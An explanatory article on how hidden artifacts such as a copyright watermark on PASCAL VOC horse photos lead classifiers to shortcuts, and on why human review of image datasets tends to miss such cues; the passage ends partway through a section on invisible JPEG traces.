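# Auditing image datasets for hidden artifacts, and why human inspection misses them

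## The watermark on the horse photographs

Auditing an image dataset for hidden artifacts means searching the pictures for details that happen to correlate with their labels. Each picture is labelled with what it shows, such as "horse" or "car". Researchers use these datasets to build classifiers, programs that take in a new picture and return a score for each possible label. A modern classifier's rules come from a training procedure rather than being written by hand. The procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit the labels on the example pictures. Anything in the pictures that improves the fit can become part of the rules, even if it has nothing to do with horses or cars.

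Researchers train a model on one part of the labelled pictures, the training set, and hold back the rest, the test set, to measure how well the trained model works. This division is called the train/test split. A benchmark is a dataset with a fixed split and an agreed scoring method that many groups use to compare results.

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge was an annual competition that began in 2005, and its 2007 edition became a standard benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues describe how they built the 2007 dataset in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*. They downloaded 500,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, using keywords for each of 20 classes (for horses, these included "gallop", "dressage" and "farrier"). Annotators then worked through a random selection and marked the objects that belonged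 to the 20 classes. The final dataset had 9,963 images. The organisers wanted personal photographs because these weren't taken with object recognition in mind, and they used a script to choose the pictures so that researchers' tastes wouldn't bias the sample.

About a fifth of the horse pictures in this carefully gathered collection carry a copyright watermark at the bottom or in the bottom left corner. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) first reported the watermark in *Analyzing Classifiers*. An overlapping team, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), discussed it at more length in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* and called it a source tag.

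### How the tag came to light

The 2015 paper measured how much two kinds of classifier depend on an object's surroundings. One was a deep neural network, which passes the image through many layers of simple calculations. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that describes many small patches of an image and summarises how they differ, as a group, from typical patches learned from the training images. It then uses a weighted sum to turn that summary into a score for each class.

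To see what drove the scores, the team drew heatmaps, which are pictures the same shape as the input, coloured to show how much each part contributed to the model's output. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the model's calculations to divide the final score among the pixels. A pixel's share can be positive or negative, since parts of an image can count against a label as well as for it.

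On one horse photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while nearly all the heat in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was in the bottom left corner, well away from the animal. When the researchers looked closely at that corner, they found the tag. A heatmap only marks a place, so a person still has to work out what is there and whether it belongs. Samek and Müller (2019) point out in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a single test image can be enough to catch this kind of misbehaviour, whereas ordinary scoring needs a large test set and in this case missed it anyway.

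A heatmap could mislead, so the team checked by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The classifier had correctly found no horse in a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, but it returned "horse" after the team pasted the tag into the corner.

These edits show that the tag can flip the decision on individual pictures, but they don't show how many horse images depend on it. Bach and colleagues also averaged the heatmaps over a sample of horse images, and the bottom left corner stayed hot, so the first photograph was not an isolated case.

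### Why the score looked normal

VOC scores a classifier by average precision. The classifier ranks all the test images by its confidence that they contain a horse. At any point in the ranking, precision is the share of images above that point that contain a horse, and recall is the share of all horse images that are above it. Average precision is the mean of eleven precision values, one for each recall level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each value is the highest precision the classifier reaches at that recall or higher. A ranking that puts every horse image first scores 100%, while a random ranking scores roughly the share of horse images in the test set, which here is 274 out of 4,952, or about 5.5%.

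For "horse", the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% and the network 81.60%, a difference that Lapuschkin and colleagues did not find statistically significant. The class looked like a success for the older Fisher vector method, which averaged 59.99% over all 20 classes, compared with the network's 72.12%. Its horse score would also have beaten the best entry in the original 2007 competition, which reached 77.5%.

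By a rough calculation, the tag could account for only part of that 80.45%. Suppose a program could detect nothing but the tag, and suppose that exactly a fifth of the horse images in the test set had it and no other image did. The program would rank the tagged horses first and everything else in random order. Its precision would be perfect at three of the eleven recall levels (0, 0.1 and 0.2) and about 12% or lower at the other eight, which gives an average precision of about 33%. That is about six times the chance score for a program that can't recognise horses, but it is far below 80%, so the real classifier must have used other cues too. Many of the other horse pictures come from riding tournaments, and there the heatmaps highlighted hurdles and obstacles. Cropping the tag out of every image would therefore not have been enough to produce a classifier that recognises horses.

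The test set could not expose the classifier's reliance on the watermark, because some of its horse photographs carried the same watermark. VOC 2007 has 287 images with horses in its training part and 274 in its test part, all from the same download. If a fifth of these 561 images carry the watermark, a random split will put about 56 of them in each part, give or take a few. The test score then measures how well a classifier does on more pictures collected the same way, where the watermark is a useful clue. The score no longer applies to photographs from other sources, where horses do not come with the watermark.

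The organisers kept the test labels secret until the competition was over, so that nobody could inflate a score by tuning a method to them. Secret labels don't protect against an artifact that the training and test images share, because a classifier can learn it from the training images alone.

Testing a method on pictures from another source can raise the suspicion that it relies on a hidden artifact. Everingham and colleagues asked competitors to run their methods, trained on the 2007 images, on the 2006 test set as well. All nine methods with results on both sets did worse on the 2006 pictures, by 5.0 to 12.7 percentage points. The organisers suggested that either the 2007 images were too uniform for methods trained on them to work well on other images, or the methods had fitted "peculiarities" of the 2007 data. They named the season in which they had collected the pictures as one possible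 factor. A drop in score cannot identify the peculiarity behind it, so these figures would not have led anyone to the watermark in the corner of the horse photographs.

### Terms

A cue is any feature of an image that helps to predict its label. A mane is a cue for "horse", and in VOC 2007 so is the source tag. The tag is also an artifact, a detail that comes from how people collected or processed the images and is not part of what the label names. Its link with the label is a spurious correlation, which holds in the dataset but may not hold outside it. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on such a correlation. A model that uses a shortcut to get right answers on its test set is a Clever Hans predictor.

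The last of these names comes, by coincidence, from another horse, Clever Hans, who appeared to do arithmetic before audiences in Germany in the early 1900s. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst demonstrated that the horse was responding to involuntary body language that its trainer didn't know he was showing. Samek and Müller put the horse's success rate at about 90%.

Not all spurious correlations involve artifacts. On pictures of boats, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps mostly highlighted the water beneath them. Boats do float on water, so this cue isn't an accident of how the organisers gathered the photographs, but it fails when a boat is on land. The classifier labelled a picture of a shipwreck ashore "aeroplane", while the network still drew positive evidence from the hull's outline. Average precision for boats was 70.88% for the Fisher vector classifier and 77.20% for the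 network, a modest gap given how much their methods differ.

Bach and colleagues measured how much a classifier relies on an object's surroundings. They divided the average relevance per pixel outside the annotators' box around the object by the average inside it. For the Fisher vector classifier, the ratio was particularly high for boats and aeroplanes, where the classifier relied heavily on water and sky. They admit the measure is crude, because a rectangular box around a slanting aeroplane includes a good deal of sky. It also doesn't distinguish a lake from a watermark, since both lie outside the box. Telling them apart requires a judgement about what the label means and where the detail came from. An editor can paint out a watermark without removing anything that belongs to a horse. Water is harder to judge, because a person trying to identify a blurry shape on a lake would reasonably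 use it too.

### A fault in the data and a fault in the model

Both classifiers were tested on the same tagged horse pictures, but only one of them used the tag. An artifact is therefore a property of the dataset, while a shortcut is a property of a particular model trained on it. An inspection can find either one and miss the other.

Lapuschkin and colleagues give several reasons why the two models behaved differently. The Fisher vector classifier summarises the whole image and seven smaller areas of it, each in its own block of numbers, which makes it easy for the training procedure to put heavy weight on whatever regularly appears in one region. The VOC 2007 training set is also small and not very varied. The network had already learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection whose categories include zebras and sorrel horses, so training on VOC had only to adapt what it had learned. These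 reasons are plausible, but the comparison is not clean, because the network's VOC training used the 2012 edition and the Fisher vector classifier learned from the 2007 edition. If the tag was rarer in the 2012 pictures, that could account for some of the difference. The result shows only that this network did not use this watermark, so it does not establish that neural networks in general are immune to watermarks.

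A dataset audit is a systematic search of the images and labels for artifacts and other faults, while a model audit examines how one trained model arrives at its outputs. The horse case was a model audit that happened to uncover a fault in the data, and that depended heavily on which model was examined. If the researchers had drawn heatmaps of horses only for the network, they would have seen the heat on horses and riders and missed the tag, leaving it in the data for the next classifier to pick up. Finding a tag in a dataset, in turn, does not show whether a given model relies on it. Bach and colleagues recommended using heatmaps both when collecting data and when choosing a model. Where the heat falls on the wrong thing, they advised developers to pick another model or extend the dataset until the artifact no longer supports the decision.

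By then the dataset was eight years old. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that its artifacts had escaped detection for "almost a decade", even though people had handled the pictures. The annotators worked together in a single supervised session at the University of Leeds, and one of the organisers afterwards checked every annotation. When Everingham and colleagues wrote up the challenge, they knew of only one mistake, a frontal object whose viewpoint an annotator had left unspecified. But the organiser was checking the labels, and the watermarked horse pictures were labelled correctly, so the check would not have flagged them.

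The organisers also considered bias in the images. They report one small case in which the collection had too many Christmas trees, because Flickr listed recent pictures first and they had downloaded the images in January. Their slides, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues), add others, including the effect of searching by keyword and the loss of images that contained only many small objects. The watermark is on neither list. Samek and Müller assume that nobody had systematically checked the thousands of images for such artifacts, and add that anyone who had might easily have missed the watermark.

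## What it costs to look at every image, and what full reviews have found

The annotators of VOC 2007 had little reason to report the watermark on the horse pictures. Dataset makers ask annotators what each picture shows, and the task doesn't include comparing the pictures of one class with those of another.

### How pictures get into a benchmark

ImageNet shows the process on a larger scale. The version most researchers use has 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels private, so researchers usually report scores on the validation set, which is labelled but not used for training.

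Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in their paper on the ImageNet challenge, describe how the dataset's makers collected and checked its images. For each category, the makers sent its name and synonyms to several image search engines. To get more results, they added words from broader categories ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check the results. Workers saw a set of candidate images with a definition of the category and decided whether each image contained the thing defined. Several workers voted on every image, with more votes for difficult categories such as "Burmese cat" than for easy ones such as "cat".

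A worker who sorted candidates for "horse" under this system might well have seen the same watermark several times. But all the pictures on the screen were candidates for one category, so the worker had no pictures of cars or sofas to compare them with and couldn't see that the watermark appeared only on horse pictures. Workers also weren't asked about watermarks, and a majority vote doesn't expose a watermark when the picture does show a horse and "yes" is the correct answer.

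The makers' quality checks had people answer the same question as the workers, whether an image contained the object. An independent group reviewed a sample of 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the accepted images did. The organisers also checked 1,500 test images and found five wrong labels.

### The hours

The time a full review takes depends on what the viewer has to decide. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Andrej Karpathy (2014) describes labelling 1,500 ImageNet test images by hand to compare a person with GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 challenge. He averaged about one image a minute, choosing up to five of the 1,000 categories for each. He recognised some images quickly, but others, such as unusual breeds of dog, took several minutes. He writes that he enjoyed only about the first 200.

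People can answer a yes-or-no question much faster. In the talk *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng (2017), two of ImageNet's makers, recall an early plan to have students label two images a second. They had 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each, and wanted about three people to check every candidate. This would have taken one person 600 million seconds, or roughly 19 years without a break. The rate was a planning assumption, so it is best treated as an upper limit. ImageNet's makers eventually used Mechanical Turk, where 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled the images between 2007 and 2010.

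A review of ImageNet's wild animal images went at a speed in between, about 20 seconds per viewing. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) paid experts nearly $10,000, at a per-image rate meant to work out at about $50 an hour, which implies about 200 hours of work. The experts answered six questions about each of 13,450 images. Between one and three experts saw each image, making between 29,000 and 40,000 viewings in total. The estimate of 20 seconds is rough because the fee also covered some questions about the categories.

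The table gives the hours one person would need to look at every image once.

| Images | Two a second | One every 20 seconds | One a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 56 | 167 |
| 1 million | 139 | 5,600 | 16,700 |
| 1 billion | 139,000 | 5.6 million | 16.7 million |

The first row is about the size of VOC 2007. One person could flick through every image in an hour and a half, or study them at Karpathy's pace in about a month of full-time work, so the time required can't explain why the watermark stayed hidden.

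Cost becomes an obstacle at a million images. At 20 seconds per image, a single pass takes one person nearly three working years of 2,000 hours each and costs about $280,000 at $50 an hour. For a billion images, it takes about 2,800 working years and costs $280 million. Even the fastest pass would take one person 69 working years. Russakovsky and colleagues predicted in 2014 that with billions of images, it would be impossible to get even one clean label for each.

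These figures cover one look at each image with a fixed list of questions, and every further question adds to the total. For a related contest on finding objects in scenes, ImageNet's makers needed to know which of 200 categories appeared in each of 400,000 images, or 80 million answers. They saved work by asking broad questions first, since an image with no animals doesn't need a question about cats. This method requires a list of categories in advance, which someone searching for an unknown artifact doesn't have.

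### What reviewers found when they did look

Luccioni and Rolnick's study of wild animal images found both wrong labels and a correlated cue. It covered 269 categories, with 50 validation images in each. The 20 experts had at least graduate-level training in the animals they judged, and they worked independently. By majority vote, 12.3% of the images had the wrong label. The error rate was highest for reptiles, at 27%, and lowest for birds, at 7%. Of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered and mostly nocturnal species, two were correct. Nearly all the rest showed pet ferrets inside people's houses.

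The experts also had to say whether each image had a person in it. They answered yes for 6.7% of all images, but for 61.6% (about 154 of 250) of those in five fish categories: tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar. People photograph the fish they catch, often while holding them up. These figures imply a rate under 6% in the other 264 categories, so a person is a strong cue for the five fish. The study didn't test whether any model uses this cue.

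Luccioni and Rolnick could quantify this cue because their form had a question about people and they tallied the answers by category. They also noticed that many of the jellyfish seemed to be in aquariums, but they report this as an impression, without a percentage, because the form had no question about aquariums.

Other reviews save money by using a program to choose which images people check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten datasets this way. For every image, a trained model gives each category a probability. The program takes the probability of the given label, subtracts the highest probability among the other categories, and flags the images with the lowest results. In ImageNet's validation set, it flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether each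 flagged image showed the given label, the model's preferred label, both or neither. The researchers counted an error when fewer than three of the five chose the given label. They found 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set.

This procedure is a good, inexpensive way to find wrong labels, but it would be a poor way to find the watermark. If the model had learned to use the watermark, as the Fisher vector classifier did, it would confidently classify a tagged horse picture as a horse. That prediction would match the label, so the program would not flag the picture. Reviewers would see the images on which the shortcut fails and hardly any on which it works. A tagged picture without a horse might be flagged, but Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the tags as distinctive of the horse images, so VOC had few such pictures, if any.

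Screening also misses many errors. Penquitt, Klees and Kondermann (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had crowd workers correct the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. Programs that flag suspicious labels helped them find hundreds of errors with little human effort, but even the best missed up to 66% of them.

Test sets built from pictures that models get wrong are similarly biased towards bad labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label. Part of that estimate rests on a single annotator, who also judged control images that the researchers already knew to be labeled correctly or incorrectly. Although the annotator was looking for wrong labels, they accepted 29% of those among the controls as correct. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to 44%.

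The most thorough re-annotation so far is ReImageNet, which covers the whole ImageNet validation set. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven people in-house and gave them related categories in batches. Before labelling anything, the annotators studied the pictures in each category and wrote a working definition. They then went image by image, drawing a box around every object that belonged to one of the 1,000 categories. The review found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images show more than one category and 3.8% show none. A second pass to catch remaining errors is still under way, though the team expects only small changes.

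ReImageNet's annotators were better placed than the Mechanical Turk workers to notice an artifact. They looked through each category as a group before labelling it, could browse many pictures at once in a grid, and had a group chat for anything odd. Their questions in the chat led the team to revise category names and definitions mid-project and to add tags for things like toys, drawings and reflections.

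But their annotations were still almost entirely about objects. One of the new tags marks an object that can be identified only by reading text in the picture, such as a label on a container. It wouldn't apply to a web address in the corner of a horse photograph, because the horse is recognisable without the text. An angler wouldn't get a box, because "person" isn't one of ImageNet's categories, though his T-shirt might get one. Counting which categories appear together in the boxes could reveal some cues, but only those among ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

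Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object. They dropped this rule because annotators were zooming in on things a few dozen pixels wide, and the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The final rule was to label what stands out on first viewing. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also directs annotators away from small marks at the edges of the image.

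The team also used models to help people remember the 1,000 categories. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier stage of the work, which covered 625 categories. Annotators saw a model's top 20 guesses beside each picture, which prevented many omissions. The guesses were all names of ImageNet categories, so they could remind an annotator of a forgotten object but not of a watermark.

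Over twelve years, published estimates of wrong labels in ImageNet rose from 0.3% in the organisers' own check to 5.8% and then to about 12%. The first figure is for the test set and the others are for the validation set, but the two sets should be similar because the organisers collected them together and split them at random. Some of the rise comes from stricter definitions of a wrong label. Still, people had been looking for wrong labels from the start and had a clear question to ask about each image, whereas reviewers looking for an unknown artifact have much less to guide them.

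### Which pictures to look at first

When a reviewer can't look at every image, which ones they look at can matter more than how many. If a fifth of the 561 horse pictures in VOC 2007 carry the tag, that is about 112 pictures, or 1.1% of the dataset.

A reviewer who draws 100 pictures at random should expect to see about one tagged horse. The chance of seeing none is 32%, and the chance of seeing at least two, the minimum needed to suspect a pattern, is only 31%. A reviewer who looks at 50 horse pictures should expect ten tags, and the chance of seeing fewer than two is below one in 5,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing the tag at least twice, a reviewer needs about 22 horse pictures or about 420 random ones.

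Finding the tag in ten of 50 horse pictures doesn't yet show that it is linked to the label, because the tag might appear throughout the dataset. The reviewer should therefore spend the other 50 pictures on other classes. If the tag occurs only on horses, the reviewer will find ten tags among the horse pictures and none among the rest. If the tag were equally common in both groups, all ten would fall among the horses about once in 1,700 tries. A reviewer who samples by class therefore has good evidence of a spurious correlation after 100 pictures, while one who draws 100 at random will most likely have found only one tagged picture.

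If the VOC annotators saw the pictures in no particular order, they met a tagged horse about once in every 90 pictures that ended up in the dataset. Karpathy had less chance of noticing an artifact, because his 1,500 test images came from 1,000 categories. He saw one or two of each, so an artifact on a fifth of one category's images would probably not have appeared among them. He also had 13 training examples beside each category name, two or three of which would have carried such an artifact, but he was using them to tell categories apart.

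Viewing by class is quick enough to do for a whole benchmark. Fifty pictures from each of VOC's 20 classes, 1,000 pictures in all, take under six hours to view at 20 seconds each. The same sample from ImageNet's 1,000 categories is 50,000 pictures and takes about 280 hours, not much more than Luccioni and Rolnick paid for. But an artifact on 2% of a class would appear only about once in 50 pictures, which is no better than the random draw did with the horses. The calculation also assumes that the viewer notices every tag on the screen, which is optimistic.

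### Who has a reason to do it

A useful check of VOC might take only a day, but finding the artifact took eight years and a heatmap, partly, it seems, because dataset makers put their effort elsewhere. In their talk, Li and Deng list scale among the things they did right, and contrast ImageNet's 15 million images with earlier projects that recorded more detail about fewer pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues write that labeling so many images on a reasonable budget meant relying on people without expert knowledge, and they accepted that some species would be mislabeled.

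Researchers who use a finished benchmark have reasons to leave it as it is. Luccioni and Rolnick note that reviewers of scientific papers often ask for results on ImageNet. Those results are useful because they can be compared with other papers' results, and anyone who corrects the data loses that comparison. Volkov and colleagues warn that scores on their new labels can't be compared directly with scores from the past decade. Several teams had already published corrections, but most people still use the 2012 labels. Cleaning a benchmark helps the field, but a paper that reports the old score is easier to publish. This explanation is inferred from how researchers behave, since none of these studies asked them about their motives.

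Complete written records could save some of the work of inspecting images, but many datasets lack them. *Benchmark Blindspots*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft (Despan, 2025), checked 52 datasets used in highly cited papers from a leading computer vision journal against a list of 27 items. Overall, 37% of the expected information was missing. The records nearly always gave the source of the images, but 69% omitted how many people had labelled them, and 62.5% omitted what training those people had. More heavily cited datasets were no better documented. One person coded each dataset, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the gaps are large. Someone reading such records could learn that the images came from Flickr, as VOC's did, without learning what the annotators had been asked to look for.

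The problem is more serious for medical images, because they are scarce and heavily reused. Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2026), in *State of abdominal CT datasets*, reviewed 45 public collections of abdominal CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images, and found that 51% of the cases were reused from other collections. Using only the published documentation, they also rated the 22 larger collections for seven kinds of bias, including whether the scans came from a narrow range of machines. Such a review can show that a collection came from one scanner, but not whether the scanner left a mark on the images.

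An artifact can spread when one dataset reuses another's images. A collection of 22 scans published in 2010 supplied about a tenth of a larger liver dataset in 2018, and a third dataset reuses all of the larger one's cases under another name. If the 2010 scans have an artifact, all three datasets have it. A developer who trained a model on one of them and tested it on another would mistake the result for an independent check.

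## Why a careful viewer misses a correlated cue

Sorting the pictures by class puts the tagged horses on the screen, but a viewer can still miss the tag. The viewer has to notice a small mark in a corner while looking at a horse, and to realise that the mark goes with the label, which requires comparing these pictures with others no longer on the screen. The cue also has to be visible to the human eye. Attention, comparison and visibility are separate problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

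### Attention

Every watermark in VOC 2007 had appeared on some annotator's screen. The natural guess is that the annotators looked at the horse and ignored the watermark in the corner, as their task encouraged them to, but the published accounts of VOC don't record where they looked.

Experiments on inattentional blindness make the guess plausible. The term means failing to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris, people watch a video of two teams passing a ball and count the passes made by the team in white. Partway through, an actor in a gorilla suit walks into the game, pounds her chest and leaves. According to a review by Wolfe (2022), about half the viewers fail to report the gorilla, even when asked about it in several ways.

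Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) ran a version with radiologists, who search images for a living. The radiologists searched stacks of CT slices for suspicious lung nodules, and the experimenters had put a picture of a gorilla into a handful of the slices. Only four of the 24 radiologists noticed it, and none of the novices did (*The invisible 800-pound gorilla*). Expertise helped a little here, and skilled basketball players are also more likely than novices to see the gorilla in the ball game. But the same paper argues that expertise can also worsen the blindness, so hiring experts isn't a dependable fix.

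Evidence from medical images is limited. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found only five papers that tested for it in radiology, though some used realistic findings, such as a large breast mass, instead of a gorilla. The review also describes a related problem in which noticing one abnormality in an image can make a radiologist less likely to notice the next. An annotator who has found the horse is in a similar position but has even less reason than a radiologist to keep looking.

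VOC differs from these experiments in two ways. The gorilla appears briefly in one session, whereas the VOC annotators would have met the watermark many times, and the gorilla studies don't show how many repeats it takes before people notice. The gorilla is also so strange that anyone who sees it is likely to mention it, but a watermark on a photograph from the web is ordinary. The annotators may have seen plenty of them and thought nothing of it, in which case their attention wasn't the problem. The experiments show that trained people can miss a large and obvious thing while doing another job, but they don't establish whether the VOC annotators did.

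A reviewer who already suspects watermarks can look for them specifically, but they are rare, and people often miss rare targets. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in simulated airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the displays did. They also became much quicker to answer that there was no tool when tools were rare.

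Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these people had seen the tool, but too late to stop themselves pressing the wrong key. They showed 20 young adults 1,400 displays each, with 3 to 18 objects per display. Tools appeared in 50% of the displays in one block, 10% in another and 2% in the longest. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

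| Displays with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections, the second group missed 8%, 19% and 27%, much like the first group, so a good share of the misses were slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that rarity has no effect on errors once people can correct themselves, but their data can't support that. Even with corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10%, and with ten people in the group, a real rise of that size could easily fall short of statistical significance.

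Later work has mostly confirmed that rarity matters and has narrowed down what it does. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell displays with a target from displays without one, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before answering "yes". Rarity had no clear effect on sensitivity, with an average difference of 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). But the criterion became stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (interval 1.46 to 2.14), meaning that people were much less willing to say a target was there.

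The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which often means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable data. The shift was also about one standard deviation larger in experiments where participants learned after every display whether they had been right. Someone reviewing a dataset normally gets no such feedback, so Caruso and colleagues' average likely overstates the problem for dataset reviewers.

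Results from working professionals are mixed. According to a trade-press summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that readers of breast scans missed 30% of cancers in their clinical setting but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) report in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners miss rare targets too. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity. They note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, whereas their own participants answered in under three seconds.

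The rarity of targets in these studies closely matches that in a dataset review, since tagged horses make up about 1.1% of VOC. The pace matches only the fastest kind of review, the two-images-a-second plan for ImageNet, and hardly resembles Karpathy's one image a minute. If reviewers know what to look for, VOC's watermark may not even count as very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items and spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An artifact on a fifth of the pictures in one ImageNet category appears in only 0.02% of the whole dataset. Sorting by class is also useful because it raises the rate within the affected class to 20% in both datasets.

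The largest difference between the search experiments and a dataset audit is that every participant in the experiments knew what the target was. An auditor looking for unknown artifacts doesn't, so miss rates from a search for tools can't be applied to a search for anything odd. Reviewers who took their time might do better than the laboratory figures at finding a mark they had in mind, but the gorilla study is the closer comparison for a mark they hadn't thought of.

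### Comparison

Even a viewer who notices the watermark on a picture of a horse can't tell from that picture alone whether the watermark predicts the label, because a correlation is a property of many pictures together. To establish it, the viewer needs to count the horse pictures with and without the watermark, and the other pictures with and without it.

The table gives these counts for three imaginary sets of 200 pictures, each with 40 horses.

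| | Tagged horses | Untagged horses | Tagged others | Untagged others | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag only on horses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 160 | 0.41 |
| Tag four times as common on horses | 8 | 32 | 8 | 152 | 0.22 |
| Tag equally common on both | 8 | 32 | 32 | 128 | 0 |

The last column gives the phi coefficient, a standard measure of correlation for a table of four counts. If the counts are a, b, c and d in the order of the columns, phi is (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)). It is 0 when the tag is equally common in both groups, and 1 when every horse image has the tag and no other image does.

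A viewer who looks only at horses sees eight tags among 40 pictures in every row and can't tell the rows apart. Remembering every tagged picture, horse or not, isn't enough either. In the second row, a horse is four times as likely as anything else to have a tag, but the tags seem unrelated to horses because eight are on horses and eight are on other things. In the third row, the tag is no clue at all, but it could seem to count against "horse" because most of the tagged pictures aren't horses. Counting the untagged pictures would correct both impressions, but viewers have no reason to remember those pictures.

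The correlation can also be modest even when the cue is perfectly reliable. If 112 of VOC's 561 horse pictures have the watermark and none of the other 9,402 pictures do, the correlation (phi) is about 0.44. A classifier can then label every watermarked picture as a horse without error. But four out of five horse pictures have no watermark, so a viewer who suspects the link and checks the next horse picture will usually not find one.

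A viewer can check one suspected cue against one class with pencil and paper, using a table of four counts. Ten possible cues and VOC's 20 classes require 200 such tables, or 800 counts, and nobody can keep those in their head while doing something else. Luccioni and Rolnick's experts didn't have to rely on memory, because they recorded the people in the fish pictures on a form.

One experiment gives some idea of how well people do without a form. Torralba and Efros (2011) invented a game called Name That Dataset, in which a program identifies which dataset a picture came from. Programs of the time did well at it, even though researchers meant each dataset to represent the visual world in general. Torralba and Efros also found that a model trained on one dataset did badly on others. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with newer and much larger collections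 and had people play it as well.

Their main experiment used three collections: YFCC, with 100 million pictures from Flickr; CC, with 12 million from around the internet; and DataComp, with a billion from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web. They trained a network on a million pictures from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the right dataset 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from six. Accuracy was above 62% every time and above 80% in 16 of the 20.

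As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorise a small enough training set, but it did no better than chance on new pictures. The high scores on the real datasets therefore reflect actual differences between them.

The human players were 20 researchers with a background in machine learning, 14 of whom had worked in computer vision. Each judged 100 pictures with no time limit and could browse as many labelled examples as they liked while deciding. On average they got 45.4% right. Only two scored above 50%, and those with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest.

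This comes close to testing whether people can pick up a link between pictures and labels by careful viewing, and they can, a little. Their descriptions of what they looked for suggest where they went wrong. Six said YFCC pictures had people in them, but someone also listed people as a sign of DataComp, and all three datasets contain plenty of them. Cartoons appeared on the lists for both CC and DataComp. The participants had noticed real features of the pictures but hadn't established that these were more common in one dataset than in the others. The four counts guard against this mistake. Some cues were better, such as DataComp's white backgrounds, which three people mentioned. Liu and He think simple cues like this one helped people beat chance.

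The human eye accounts for at most part of the gap between 45.4% and 84.7%. Much of the network's advantage seems to come from how many examples it can compare and how efficiently the training uses them. It had learned from three million labelled pictures, far more than any of the players could have looked at. When Liu and He trained it on 10,000 pictures from each dataset, without the usual randomly altered copies, it scored 43.2%, slightly below the people. With altered copies of the same pictures, it reached 72.4%.

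### Visibility

Some of the advantage could also come from details that people can't see, such as the faint traces that different compression software leaves in the pixels. To test this, Liu and He damaged the training and test pictures in ways that ought to destroy such traces and trained the network again. It still scored 78.1% with heavy blur, 75.1% with strong random noise, and 68.4% on pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

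They conclude that faint traces aren't the main explanation, and the figures support this. A picture that small keeps little of its original fine detail, but it can still show a white background. However, the tests don't measure how much the traces contributed to accuracy on the undamaged images. Blurring and shrinking also remove visible content, so the drop in accuracy could come from losing either the traces or that content.

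In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, for other programs to use. They tested whether the features record how the picture was taken and saved as well as what is in it. The most thorough part of their work concerns JPEG, the usual format for photographs, which makes files smaller by discarding fine detail. Whoever saves the picture picks a quality level, and the software may also store colour more coarsely than brightness, a step called chroma subsampling. At ordinary settings, the result looks like any other photograph.

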